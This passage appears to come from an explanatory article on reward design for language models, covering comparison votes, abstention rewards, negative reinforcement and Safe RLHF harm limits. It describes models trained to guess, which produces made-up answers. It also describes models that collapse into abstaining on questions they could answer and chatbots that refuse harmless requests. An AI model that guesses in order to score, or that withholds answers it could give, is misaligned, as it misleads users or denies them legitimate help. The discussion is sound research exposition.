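The proof also assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on their first. People may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make a passing preference look firm. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated data that met their assumptions. In these simulations, forced votes alone were little better than chance for deciding whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the answers or ask for more information. Adding both repeat questions and an abstain option solved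 the problem.

An abstain button would show how often people abstain, but not whether they object to both answers. The researchers' neutral class includes ties, refusals to choose and answers that people can't compare. In an extension, they separate ties from answers people can't compare, but a tie could still mean either "both are fine" or "both are bad". Separate buttons for these would show how common each is.

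Arena already has a separate "both are bad" button, so it can measure how often users reject both answers without changing its site. Lasting disagreement would be harder to measure, because the data probably contain few cases of one person judging the same two answers twice. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that Arena prompts almost never recur across pairs of models.

### When comparisons train predictions of danger

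Comparisons can also distort a model's estimate of how likely harm is. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated robot arm that pushed a small cube past a fragile object. A language model read a description of each push and assigned a probability to each of 12 outcomes. Nine of these were hazards, in which the cube fell or something hit the object.

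The researchers calculated the true probabilities by running each push with 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. They trained the model on these probabilities until its hazard estimates for new layouts were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. They then continued training with comparisons, in which a simulated judge chose whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened in one run. The Bradley–Terry formula used the model's probabilities as the strengths of the two outcomes and did not account for ties.

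This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the 80 runs. For one push, the model's estimate of the hazard rose to 36.7%, but the true figure was 20.0%.

The problem arose even though the judge made no mistakes, because an outcome can win comparisons by being close to what happened, even if it never happens itself. Suppose a cube stops after 10 cm half the time and after 30 cm the other half. A guess of 20 cm is closer than 10 cm when the cube stops at 30 cm, and closer than 30 cm when it stops at 10 cm. Each distance therefore wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three a probability of one third, including 20 cm, which never occurs.

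More comparisons didn't fix the error, because even the formula's best fit was wrong. A second training method, which was given the judge's rule, used the same comparisons and kept the probability of outcomes that never occurred below 1%. It also learned from ties, which can occur when both suggested outcomes are equally wrong. The researchers didn't test how much of its advantage came from the ties.

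The practical harm depended on how the robot used the estimates. The robot wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%, when it kept the cutoff chosen before the comparison training. Choosing a new cutoff removed most of the harm, but this required the true probabilities, which developers relying on comparisons would not normally have. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that had fallen off the table but was still on it. When the researchers removed these, about 29 percentage points of probability still went to outcomes that never occurred, but the effect on decisions became small.

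The experiment used one small model, one task and a simulated judge, so it doesn't show how human votes would affect a chatbot. It also concerns a different problem from the missing zero point, since the 12 probabilities always add up to 100%. The errors mostly made the robot too cautious. Underestimating a hazard would be more dangerous, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether comparisons can also make a model do that.

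## Rewards that separate right answers, wrong answers and no answer

Votes between two chatbot answers can't show whether either is acceptable. When a question has a known answer, developers can avoid this problem by grading each response separately. A program or another AI model checks the response against an answer key and returns a reward, such as +1 for a right answer and −1, an objection, for a wrong one. Developers must also choose a reward for "I don't know". If it gets the same reward as a wrong answer, the reward no longer distinguishes an absence of approval from an objection, and the model learns to guess.

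### When guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing can never score worse than declining to answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make things up partly because most tests score a wrong answer the same as no answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on most tests guessing scores slightly higher on average than admitting ignorance.

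To discourage guessing, a wrong answer must get a lower reward than "I don't know". If both get −1 and a right answer gets +1, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is better than −1 whenever p is above zero. If "I don't know" gets 0 instead, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

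A larger penalty raises this threshold. If a wrong answer loses λ points, guessing earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t).

| Threshold for answering | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for an answer that is 70% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.2 |
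| 90% | 9 | −2.0 |
| 99% | 99 | −29.0 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 67%.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular AI tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical model that says so when it is unsure. The paper recommends adding penalties for wrong answers to these established tests, because a few separate tests for made-up answers wouldn't change what developers compete on. It also recommends stating in each question how confident a model should be before answering, so that the same model can be more cautious when errors would do more harm.

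### Testing two rewards against three

Kalai and colleagues analysed incentives but didn't train a model. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. One version of each model got +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other version got the same rewards, except that "I don't know" earned 0. A larger model judged whether the answers were right.

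The training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model respond to each question several times and compares the responses with one another:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a group has one wrong answer and one "I don't know", both get −1 under the two-valued reward, so both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-valued reward, "I don't know" has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group instead has one right answer and one "I don't know", then "I don't know" has an advantage of −1. A reward of 0 therefore makes abstaining more likely when the model's other attempts are wrong and less likely when they are right.

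The researchers tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order. Each abstention figure is 100 minus the other two.

| Model and setting | Before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
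| Llama, without documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen, without documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. For Llama with documents, the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. On hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the two-valued reward was wrong nearly every time.

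This comparison changed only the treatment of the third category, and Meta's study of heart reactions had no such comparison. But the third category here is the model's own abstention, which is much clearer than a missing heart.

The benefit was smaller for a stronger model. On CRAG with documents, wrong answers fell from 45% to between 16% and 22% for two models with 3 billion parameters, but only from 27% to 18% for one with 32 billion.

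### Choosing the reward for abstaining

Developers can also move the threshold by changing the reward for "I don't know". If the rewards are +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p*, the probability of being right, is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* with Llama on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold in theory | Right | Wrong | No answer |
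|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They concluded that a reward of 0 for abstaining was best because it gave the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions the same values as that training reward did, so it favours the model trained with it. If the evaluation counted each abstention as half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward for abstaining depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

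*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that varies with the question. It is +1 if all the model's attempts at the question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This strengthens the incentive to abstain below the 50% threshold and to answer above it, but doesn't move the threshold.

The grader also has to be accurate. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based checker, the model abstained on nearly everything. Its wrong answers fell to 3.6% and its right answers to about zero. One likely reason is that such checkers reject right answers in unexpected wording. Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right but the checker accepts only half of its right answers. The model will get +1 40% of the time and −1 the other 60%, so answering loses 0.2 points on average and abstaining scores better.

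### Models that abstain too much

Later experiments showed that the three-valued reward can make models far too cautious even when the grader is a capable model. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on a different question set, Natural Questions. The table again gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with their own method in the last column.

| Model | Before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward | *KARL* |
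|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 |
| Qwen | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Under the three-valued reward, Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions and lost almost half of its right answers. The researchers attribute this to early training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in such groups, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to find more right answers. In one run with small batches, the model abstained on every question, so all its responses earned the same reward and it stopped learning.

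*KARL* changes the reward according to whether any response in the group for a question is right. If at least one is right, the model can evidently answer the question, and both abstentions and wrong answers get −1. If none is right, abstaining gets +1. During the first stage of training, half of the questions use an ordinary two-valued reward so that the model explores what it knows. When all of them used that reward, the model could not recover, because it never abstained and so never earned the reward for abstaining.

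Whether *KARL* is better depends on how harmful errors are. It scores higher than the three-valued reward for Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8) when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. Qwen could answer few of the questions correctly, so its frequent abstention was partly appropriate.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, show that a model can also stop answering questions it knows the answers to. They trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model began each response by choosing whether to answer. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

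The hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed the rewards for those questions, the median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 100%. The model uses much of the same mechanism to decide whether to answer easy and hard questions, so penalties on hard questions can also make it stop answering easy ones.

A model that has almost stopped answering has trouble starting again. If g is the probability of answering, both the reward's effect on that choice and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model are multiplied by g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 50% but only about 0.001 when g is 0.1%. In a single run with a larger model, the probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps before it recovered. The drop in answering can also look like progress, because the average reward rises from a negative number to zero.

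GRPO causes another problem when the penalty is large. Suppose a model abstains seven times and answers once, wrongly, with a penalty of 9. The average reward is −1.125 and the standard deviation is about 2.98, so the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65. It would also be −2.65 with a penalty of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. If that one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65. So when answers are this rare, training favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a penalty of 9 to set that threshold at 90%.

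Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, so this second problem didn't affect them. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* may also have avoided the collapse because its training questions were easier. That may not be the full explanation, because without documents, a version of Llama that always answered was right on only 29% of CRAG's test questions, yet the version trained with three reward values still answered 55%.

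Che and colleagues' remedy is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

2 × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right, so honesty pays. The first term prevents a loophole. Without it, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.79 by reporting that honestly, but could earn 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

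After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold, which can be set differently for trivia and drug doses without retraining. The small model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. These results come from one family of models and short factual questions. The researchers also read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they don't know whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

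### Training on only right or only wrong answers

The experiments described so far changed the reward for abstaining. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) instead tested how much a model learns from approvals alone and from objections alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from right answers, each scored +1, and another only from wrong answers, each scored −1. Others learned from both, using GRPO or an older method called PPO.

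The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved in at least one of 256 attempts. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
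| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, a model trained only by penalizing wrong answers came within two percentage points of the best result on all three tests. With 256 attempts, it matched or beat the untrained model on every test, while the model trained only on right answers did worse than the untrained model on every test. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so small differences there mean little, but the gap on MATH is more reliable.

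Rewarding right answers concentrates probability on solutions the model has already found. This helps if the model gets one attempt, but it makes repeated attempts more alike, so extra ones add less. Penalizing wrong answers leaves more variety among attempts.

The result was even clearer with a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can work through problems at length in a "thinking" mode that the researchers turned off. Penalizing only its wrong answers raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets in thinking mode, while rewarding only its right answers brought no improvement. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had.

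After hundreds of steps, the model trained only on wrong answers got worse, while the version that also trained on right answers, at one-tenth weight, did not. The experiments cover only Qwen models, which were already strong at maths. *Beyond Variance* (2026) argues that the benefit of emphasising errors can depend on the setting. Its method pairs a hard problem the model rarely solves with an easy one it rarely fails, so each update contains both an informative approval and an informative objection.

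### How an objection moves probability

Suppose a model chooses between three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which it computes from scores called logits. If the model gives the first answer and the grader objects, training changes the three logits in proportion to −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The rejected answer's logit falls in proportion to one minus that answer's probability, and each of the other logits rises in proportion to its answer's probability. Approval reverses the signs. The table shows the effect of changing the logits by exactly these amounts.

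| Answer | Before | After an objection to the first | After an approval of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 31.8% | 68.1% |
| Second | 30% | 42.5% | 18.4% |
| Third | 20% | 25.6% | 13.5% |

The objection rules out the first answer but doesn't indicate a replacement. Most of the probability it removes goes to the second answer, because the model already gave that answer a higher probability than the third. This works well if the second answer is right.

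If only the third answer is right, the objection has mainly made another wrong answer more likely. When the grader objects to the second answer too, the third rises to 33%, but the first climbs back to 43%. A single approval of the third answer at the start would have raised it from 20% to 46%. An approval therefore helps more once the model has found the right answer, but until then the grader has nothing to approve and can still object to wrong answers.

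An objection also has little effect on a response the model is almost certain to give. Each objection pushes a response with probability p down by 1 − p, and the model gives that response a fraction p of the time, so the average push is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. Zhu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because wrong solutions contain plenty of ordinary grammar that the model shouldn't unlearn. It would be a disadvantage if the near-certain response were the problem. Google's loss for disliked videos avoids this disadvantage.

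### Neutral labels for steps in a solution

A grader can also judge each step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step was usually correct but didn't bring the solution closer, though people could also label subtly misleading steps as neutral. A neutral label differs from no feedback because someone read the step and chose that label.

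The researchers trained a model to predict whether each step of a solution was labeled good, neutral or bad. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was good, or by taking the lowest of those probabilities. They could count neutral as either good or bad. They had the model choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems.

| | Multiplying the steps | Taking the lowest step |
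|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The choice changed the result by at most four problems out of 500, so merging neutral with either of the other labels did almost no harm here. But the researchers merged them only after the model had learned all three labels, as X's ranking model learns each reaction separately. They didn't test a model trained on two labels, and they used the scores only to choose between finished solutions.

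How neutral steps are counted might have mattered more if a model had been trained to earn these scores. If neutral counts as good, a model could earn rewards for harmless steps that make no progress. In an early phase of the labelling, people extended solutions one step at a time, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable neutral steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a similar middle label, "OK", for steps that are correct but add little. It labels a step as bad if checking it would take a lot of effort, even if the step might be right.

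### From wrong answers to harmful ones

For training models to avoid harm, the clearest lesson is that giving a refusal the same reward as a failure teaches a model not to refuse, because an attempt never scores worse than a refusal and sometimes scores better. *TruthRL* confirmed this for "I don't know" answers, and Meta's heart-based reward had a similar bias.

But an accurate answer can still be harmful. If someone asks how to make a poison, an accurate answer earns +1 from a grader that checks only facts. A refusal earns 0 under the three-valued reward, and −1 under *KARL* if any of the model's other attempts is accurate. These methods teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, and could make it less likely to refuse questions it can answer but shouldn't.

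Objecting to a harmful reply also doesn't teach the model what to say instead. Suppose the three answers above are dangerous instructions, the same instructions in milder language, and a refusal. After one objection to the first, the milder instructions become the most likely reply. Objecting to harm works best when the model's next most likely reply is already safe. Otherwise, the grader has to approve the refusal as well.

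Harmfulness also can't be checked against an answer key, so developers often use a reward model to score replies. Zhu and colleagues point out that training commonly subtracts the batch average from these scores. A harmful reply can then get a positive reward because the rest of the batch was worse. In their experiments, a wrong answer always kept a negative reward.

Mistakes differ in seriousness. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, and that a penalty matched to real-world harm would have to vary with the problem, the application and the users. A developer who would accept only one dangerous error in 1,000 answers needs a penalty of 999, but GRPO can reduce that to an effective 1 when the model rarely answers. Any fixed penalty also lets right answers offset wrong ones, however serious the error, so with a penalty of 9, nine correct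 birthdays offset one wrong drug dose.

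## Safe RLHF: a separate score for harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scored a chatbot's helpfulness and harm separately and set a limit on harm to keep helpfulness from offsetting it.

### Two questions about each pair of answers

Dai and colleagues worked with 70 annotators from a data-labelling company. The annotators first labelled each answer harmful or harmless, using a list of 14 kinds of harm such as hate speech, self-harm and privacy violations. An answer counted as harmless only if it posed none of these risks. The annotators then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, ranking them once for helpfulness and once for harm.

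The two rankings can conflict. In the paper's example, someone asks how to become a serial killer, and one answer is a refusal while the other gives advice. The advice is both more helpful and more harmful. If annotators could only pick the better answer overall, they would have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves, and their votes wouldn't show how they had done it.

The harm labels also cover pairs in which neither answer is acceptable. Both answers were harmful in 44% of the 31,335 pairs used in the first round of training.

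### How the labels create a zero point

The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, using the Bradley–Terry formula. They also trained a *cost model*, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Its loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁ × C₁) − log σ(s₂ × C₂)

C₁ is the cost of the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful, and C₂ is the cost of the other answer. Each s is +1 if annotators labelled the corresponding answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless.

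The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two costs and so has no zero point. The other two terms provide one because each depends on a single cost. Suppose annotators labelled both answers harmful. Costs of 3 and 2 give a loss of 0.49, while costs of −2 and −3 give a loss of 5.49, although the costs differ by 1 in both cases. Training therefore pushes both costs above zero.

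Dai and colleagues describe the zero point as an imaginary answer on the border between harmful and harmless. A "harmful" label means the real answer is more harmful than the imaginary one, and a "harmless" label means it is less harmful.

The conference version of the paper, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), reports that a model trained only on the harm rankings, without the labels, predicted 69.5% of the rankings correctly but only 55.4% of the labels. Its scores for harmful and harmless answers overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. The cost model, trained on both rankings and labels, predicted 74.5% of the rankings and 95.6% of the labels. The labels therefore made it possible to set a limit on harm, and probably improved the model's predictions of the rankings as well.

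### A limit compared with a fixed weight

The simplest way to combine the two scores is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the reward. Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers to each of two questions, with these invented scores.

| Question and answer | Reward | Cost | Reward − cost | Reward − 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week fast: detailed, dangerous plan | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
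| Two-week fast: advice to see a doctor | 1 | −2 | 3 | 5 |
| First marathon: full training plan | 5 | −1 | 6 | 7 |
| First marathon: advice to ask a coach | 1 | −4 | 5 | 9 |

With a weight of 1 on the harm score, the dangerous fasting plan scores highest because it is so helpful. A weight of 2 fixes that, but makes the chatbot refuse to write a harmless marathon plan, because the weighted sum keeps rewarding lower harm scores even when an answer is already harmless. No fixed weight gets both questions right, because the fasting question needs a weight above 1.4 and the marathon question needs one below 1.33.

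Requiring every answer to have a harm score of zero or less solves both problems. It rules out the fasting plan, however helpful, and allows both marathon answers, so the chatbot can give the more helpful one.

Dai and colleagues started from this rule, but guaranteeing that every possible answer stays under a limit is difficult with reinforcement learning. They therefore limited the average cost instead:

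maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

To enforce the limit, training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

The *multiplier*, λ, is the weight on harm. After each update to the chatbot, training also updates the multiplier:

new λ = λ × e^(α × λ × (average cost − limit))

where α sets the speed of the change. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

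In the first round, the researchers set the limit to 0, α to 0.01 and the starting value of λ to 1. If a chatbot trained with these settings answered only the fasting question and always gave the dangerous plan, its average cost would be 3. λ would rise to 1.03 after one update and pass 1.4 after ten. The advice to see a doctor would then have the higher score.

At any given moment, then, Safe RLHF is still maximising a weighted sum, but the developer chooses how much harm to allow and training finds the weight. With a fixed weight, the developer finds out how much harm it allows only after training.

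### Three rounds of training

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot with 7 billion parameters. In each round they collected and labelled new answers, retrained the reward and cost models, and then trained the chatbot. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest version to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and lowered the limit on average cost to −3.

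According to human annotators, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The final chatbot was also more helpful. The table shows its gain over Alpaca-7B in Elo points and the win rate this implies in direct comparisons.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | +364 (89%) | +238 (80%) |
| GPT-4 | +245 (80%) | +268 (82%) |

The researchers wrote many of the test prompts to cover the 14 kinds of harm, so Alpaca-7B would probably have given far fewer harmful answers in everyday use. Other test prompts came from the same attacks that supplied training prompts, so the final chatbot might do worse against new kinds of attack. The experiment also tested only single questions, not longer conversations.

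To test a merged signal, Dai and colleagues next asked annotators only which of the first-round answers was better overall, and trained a chatbot on those judgments with ordinary RLHF. The chatbot became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed with one another 61.7% of the time on which answer was better overall, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for harm when the questions were separate.

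This is fairly direct evidence that merging weakens what a chatbot learns about harm. But the merged version lacked separate rankings, harm labels and a limit. Two further tests help to separate their effects. In the first, the researchers kept both scoring models but fixed the weight on cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. In the second, they replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on the harm labels, which reduced harm much less. The adjustable weight and the harm rankings therefore both seem to have contributed. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, which cover only the first round.

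### Llama 2's safety labels and veto

Meta used a similar design for its Llama 2 chatbots. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators chose the better of two answers under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For the safety data, they also recorded whether each answer was safe. The table compares the resulting pairs with those in Safe RLHF.

| Data | Both answers safe | One safe | Neither safe |
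|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 47% | 18% | 35% |
| Safe RLHF, round 1 | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| Safe RLHF, round 2 | 62% | 18% | 21% |
| Safe RLHF, round 3 | 83% | 11% | 6% |

Llama 2's 18% includes only pairs in which annotators preferred the safe answer. Meta left out pairs in which they preferred the unsafe one, reasoning that people would also consider a safer answer better. Approval and objection conflict most clearly in the pairs Meta left out. Safe RLHF kept such pairs by asking annotators two questions.

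Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Adding the safety labels to the safety model's training raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, at a cutoff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy at choosing between two answers rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. As in Safe RLHF, the labels helped most with judging whether an answer was acceptable.

Meta trained the chatbot on one score or the other instead of adding them. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. An answer that scored 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety therefore got 0.10. This rule works as a veto because helpfulness cannot offset a low safety score, whereas it can in the weighted sum that Meta later used with its heart-based reward.

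At the 0.15 cutoff, the veto caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test, though 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.20 would be rewarded for its helpfulness alone.

### Separate cost models since 2025

Newer experiments have repeated the main result with other models. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models that handle images as well as text, and report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used the original method on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, and the share of safe answers rose from 55% to 93%. The cost model used in training also scored these answers, so the improvement may be overstated. But GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model less harmful on 68% of prompts from HarmBench,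 a separate safety test, and more harmful on 12%.

*Pragma-VL* (2026) compares reward models for images and text. A model with separate scores for helpfulness and harm predicted people's preferences better than one with a single score. *Pragma-VL* still combines the two scores for training, using weights that depend on the question, so the result supports measuring harm separately more than it supports setting a limit on it.

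A cost model can also be useful without retraining the chatbot. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that balances reward against cost while the chatbot writes an answer.

### Rare severe harm under an average limit

A limit on average cost lets harmless answers offset harmful ones. In the fasting and marathon example, suppose people ask the two questions equally often and the limit is zero. The chatbot earns the most reward by always giving the dangerous fasting plan and refusing to write the marathon plan two thirds of the time. The average cost is exactly zero because the very low cost of the refusals offsets the high cost of the fasting plan. The chatbot is too permissive on one question and too cautious on the other. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this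 offsetting "safety compensation".

Rare harm is even easier to miss in an average. If 990 of 1,000 answers have a cost of −3 and the other ten have a cost of 20, the average cost is −2.77, well below a limit of zero.

Developers can instead limit the average cost of the worst answers, a measure called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). In this example, the worst 5% of answers have an average cost of 1.6, which would exceed the limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst answers for the same reason.

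Chittepu and colleagues tested this idea by comparing the full distribution of harm scores for the new model's answers with that for the original model's. They sorted each set of scores, then rewarded the new model for scoring lower at each point, such as the median or the worst 1%. They trained several versions, varying how much weight the worst answers received.

The version based on CVaR gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Its average harm score was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst answers scored lower, so reducing average harm can conflict with reducing the worst harm. It was also less helpful. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini rated it less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a small gap given how much the results varied between training runs. Another version, which gave the worst answers more weight without ignoring the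 rest, was rated less harmful on 28.0% of prompts and more harmful on 19.9%, and was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

Even this method doesn't guarantee fewer severe harms. Its constraint adds up the points at which the new model's harm scores are lower and ignores those at which they are higher, so a model could meet it by greatly improving ordinary answers even if its worst answers became more harmful. Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the average harm score stays below the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this by requiring high statistical confidence that a trained model meets the limit.

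Another option, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, is to penalise each answer only for falling short of a safety standard. Using Safe RLHF's costs, the formula would be

reward − λ × max(0, cost − limit)

With a large fixed λ, such as 10, the fasting plan scores −22 and the marathon plan keeps its full 5 points. Answers earn nothing for being safer than the limit requires, so very safe answers can't offset harmful ones. But a penalty this large magnifies the effect of the cost model's mistakes. The final cost model in Safe RLHF put about 14% of test answers on the wrong side of zero, and any harmless answer it judged harmful could receive a heavy penalty.

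### Disagreement about harm

The quality of a separate harm score depends on the judgements behind it, and Safe RLHF's annotators often disagreed. Asking them about helpfulness and harm in separate questions raised agreement, but not above 70%.

Annotators disagree much less about clear cases. In *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained annotators labelled 3,000 answers to prompts about subjects such as suicide, child abuse and fraud, and all three gave the same label 92% of the time. They only had to decide whether an answer was unsafe, which is easier than ranking two answers by how harmful they are.

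The cost model can represent disagreement to some extent. The label terms alone would give an answer a cost of about 0.4 if 60% of annotators label it harmful, about −0.4 if 40% do, and about −3 if 5% do. The ranking term makes these figures approximate, but a developer who wants to protect a minority of objectors can lower the cost limit, as Dai and colleagues did after the first round.

However, the cost mixes the share of people who object with the severity of the harm. A mildly rude joke and instructions for a bomb both get a label of +1. The rankings add information about severity, but they only compare answers to the same prompt, so a cost of 5 may mean different amounts of harm for different prompts. Averaging across prompts may therefore combine costs that aren't comparable.

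Researchers can also put disputed answers in a separate category. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety test, labels answers safe, unsafe or disputed, and leaves out the disputed ones when it calculates how often a chatbot is unsafe. This avoids reporting an answer as safe or unsafe when opinion is split. But if the limit on harm covers only clear cases, a chatbot can give any disputed answer without breaking it, so the developer has to decide how to handle those answers.

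### Refusing everything

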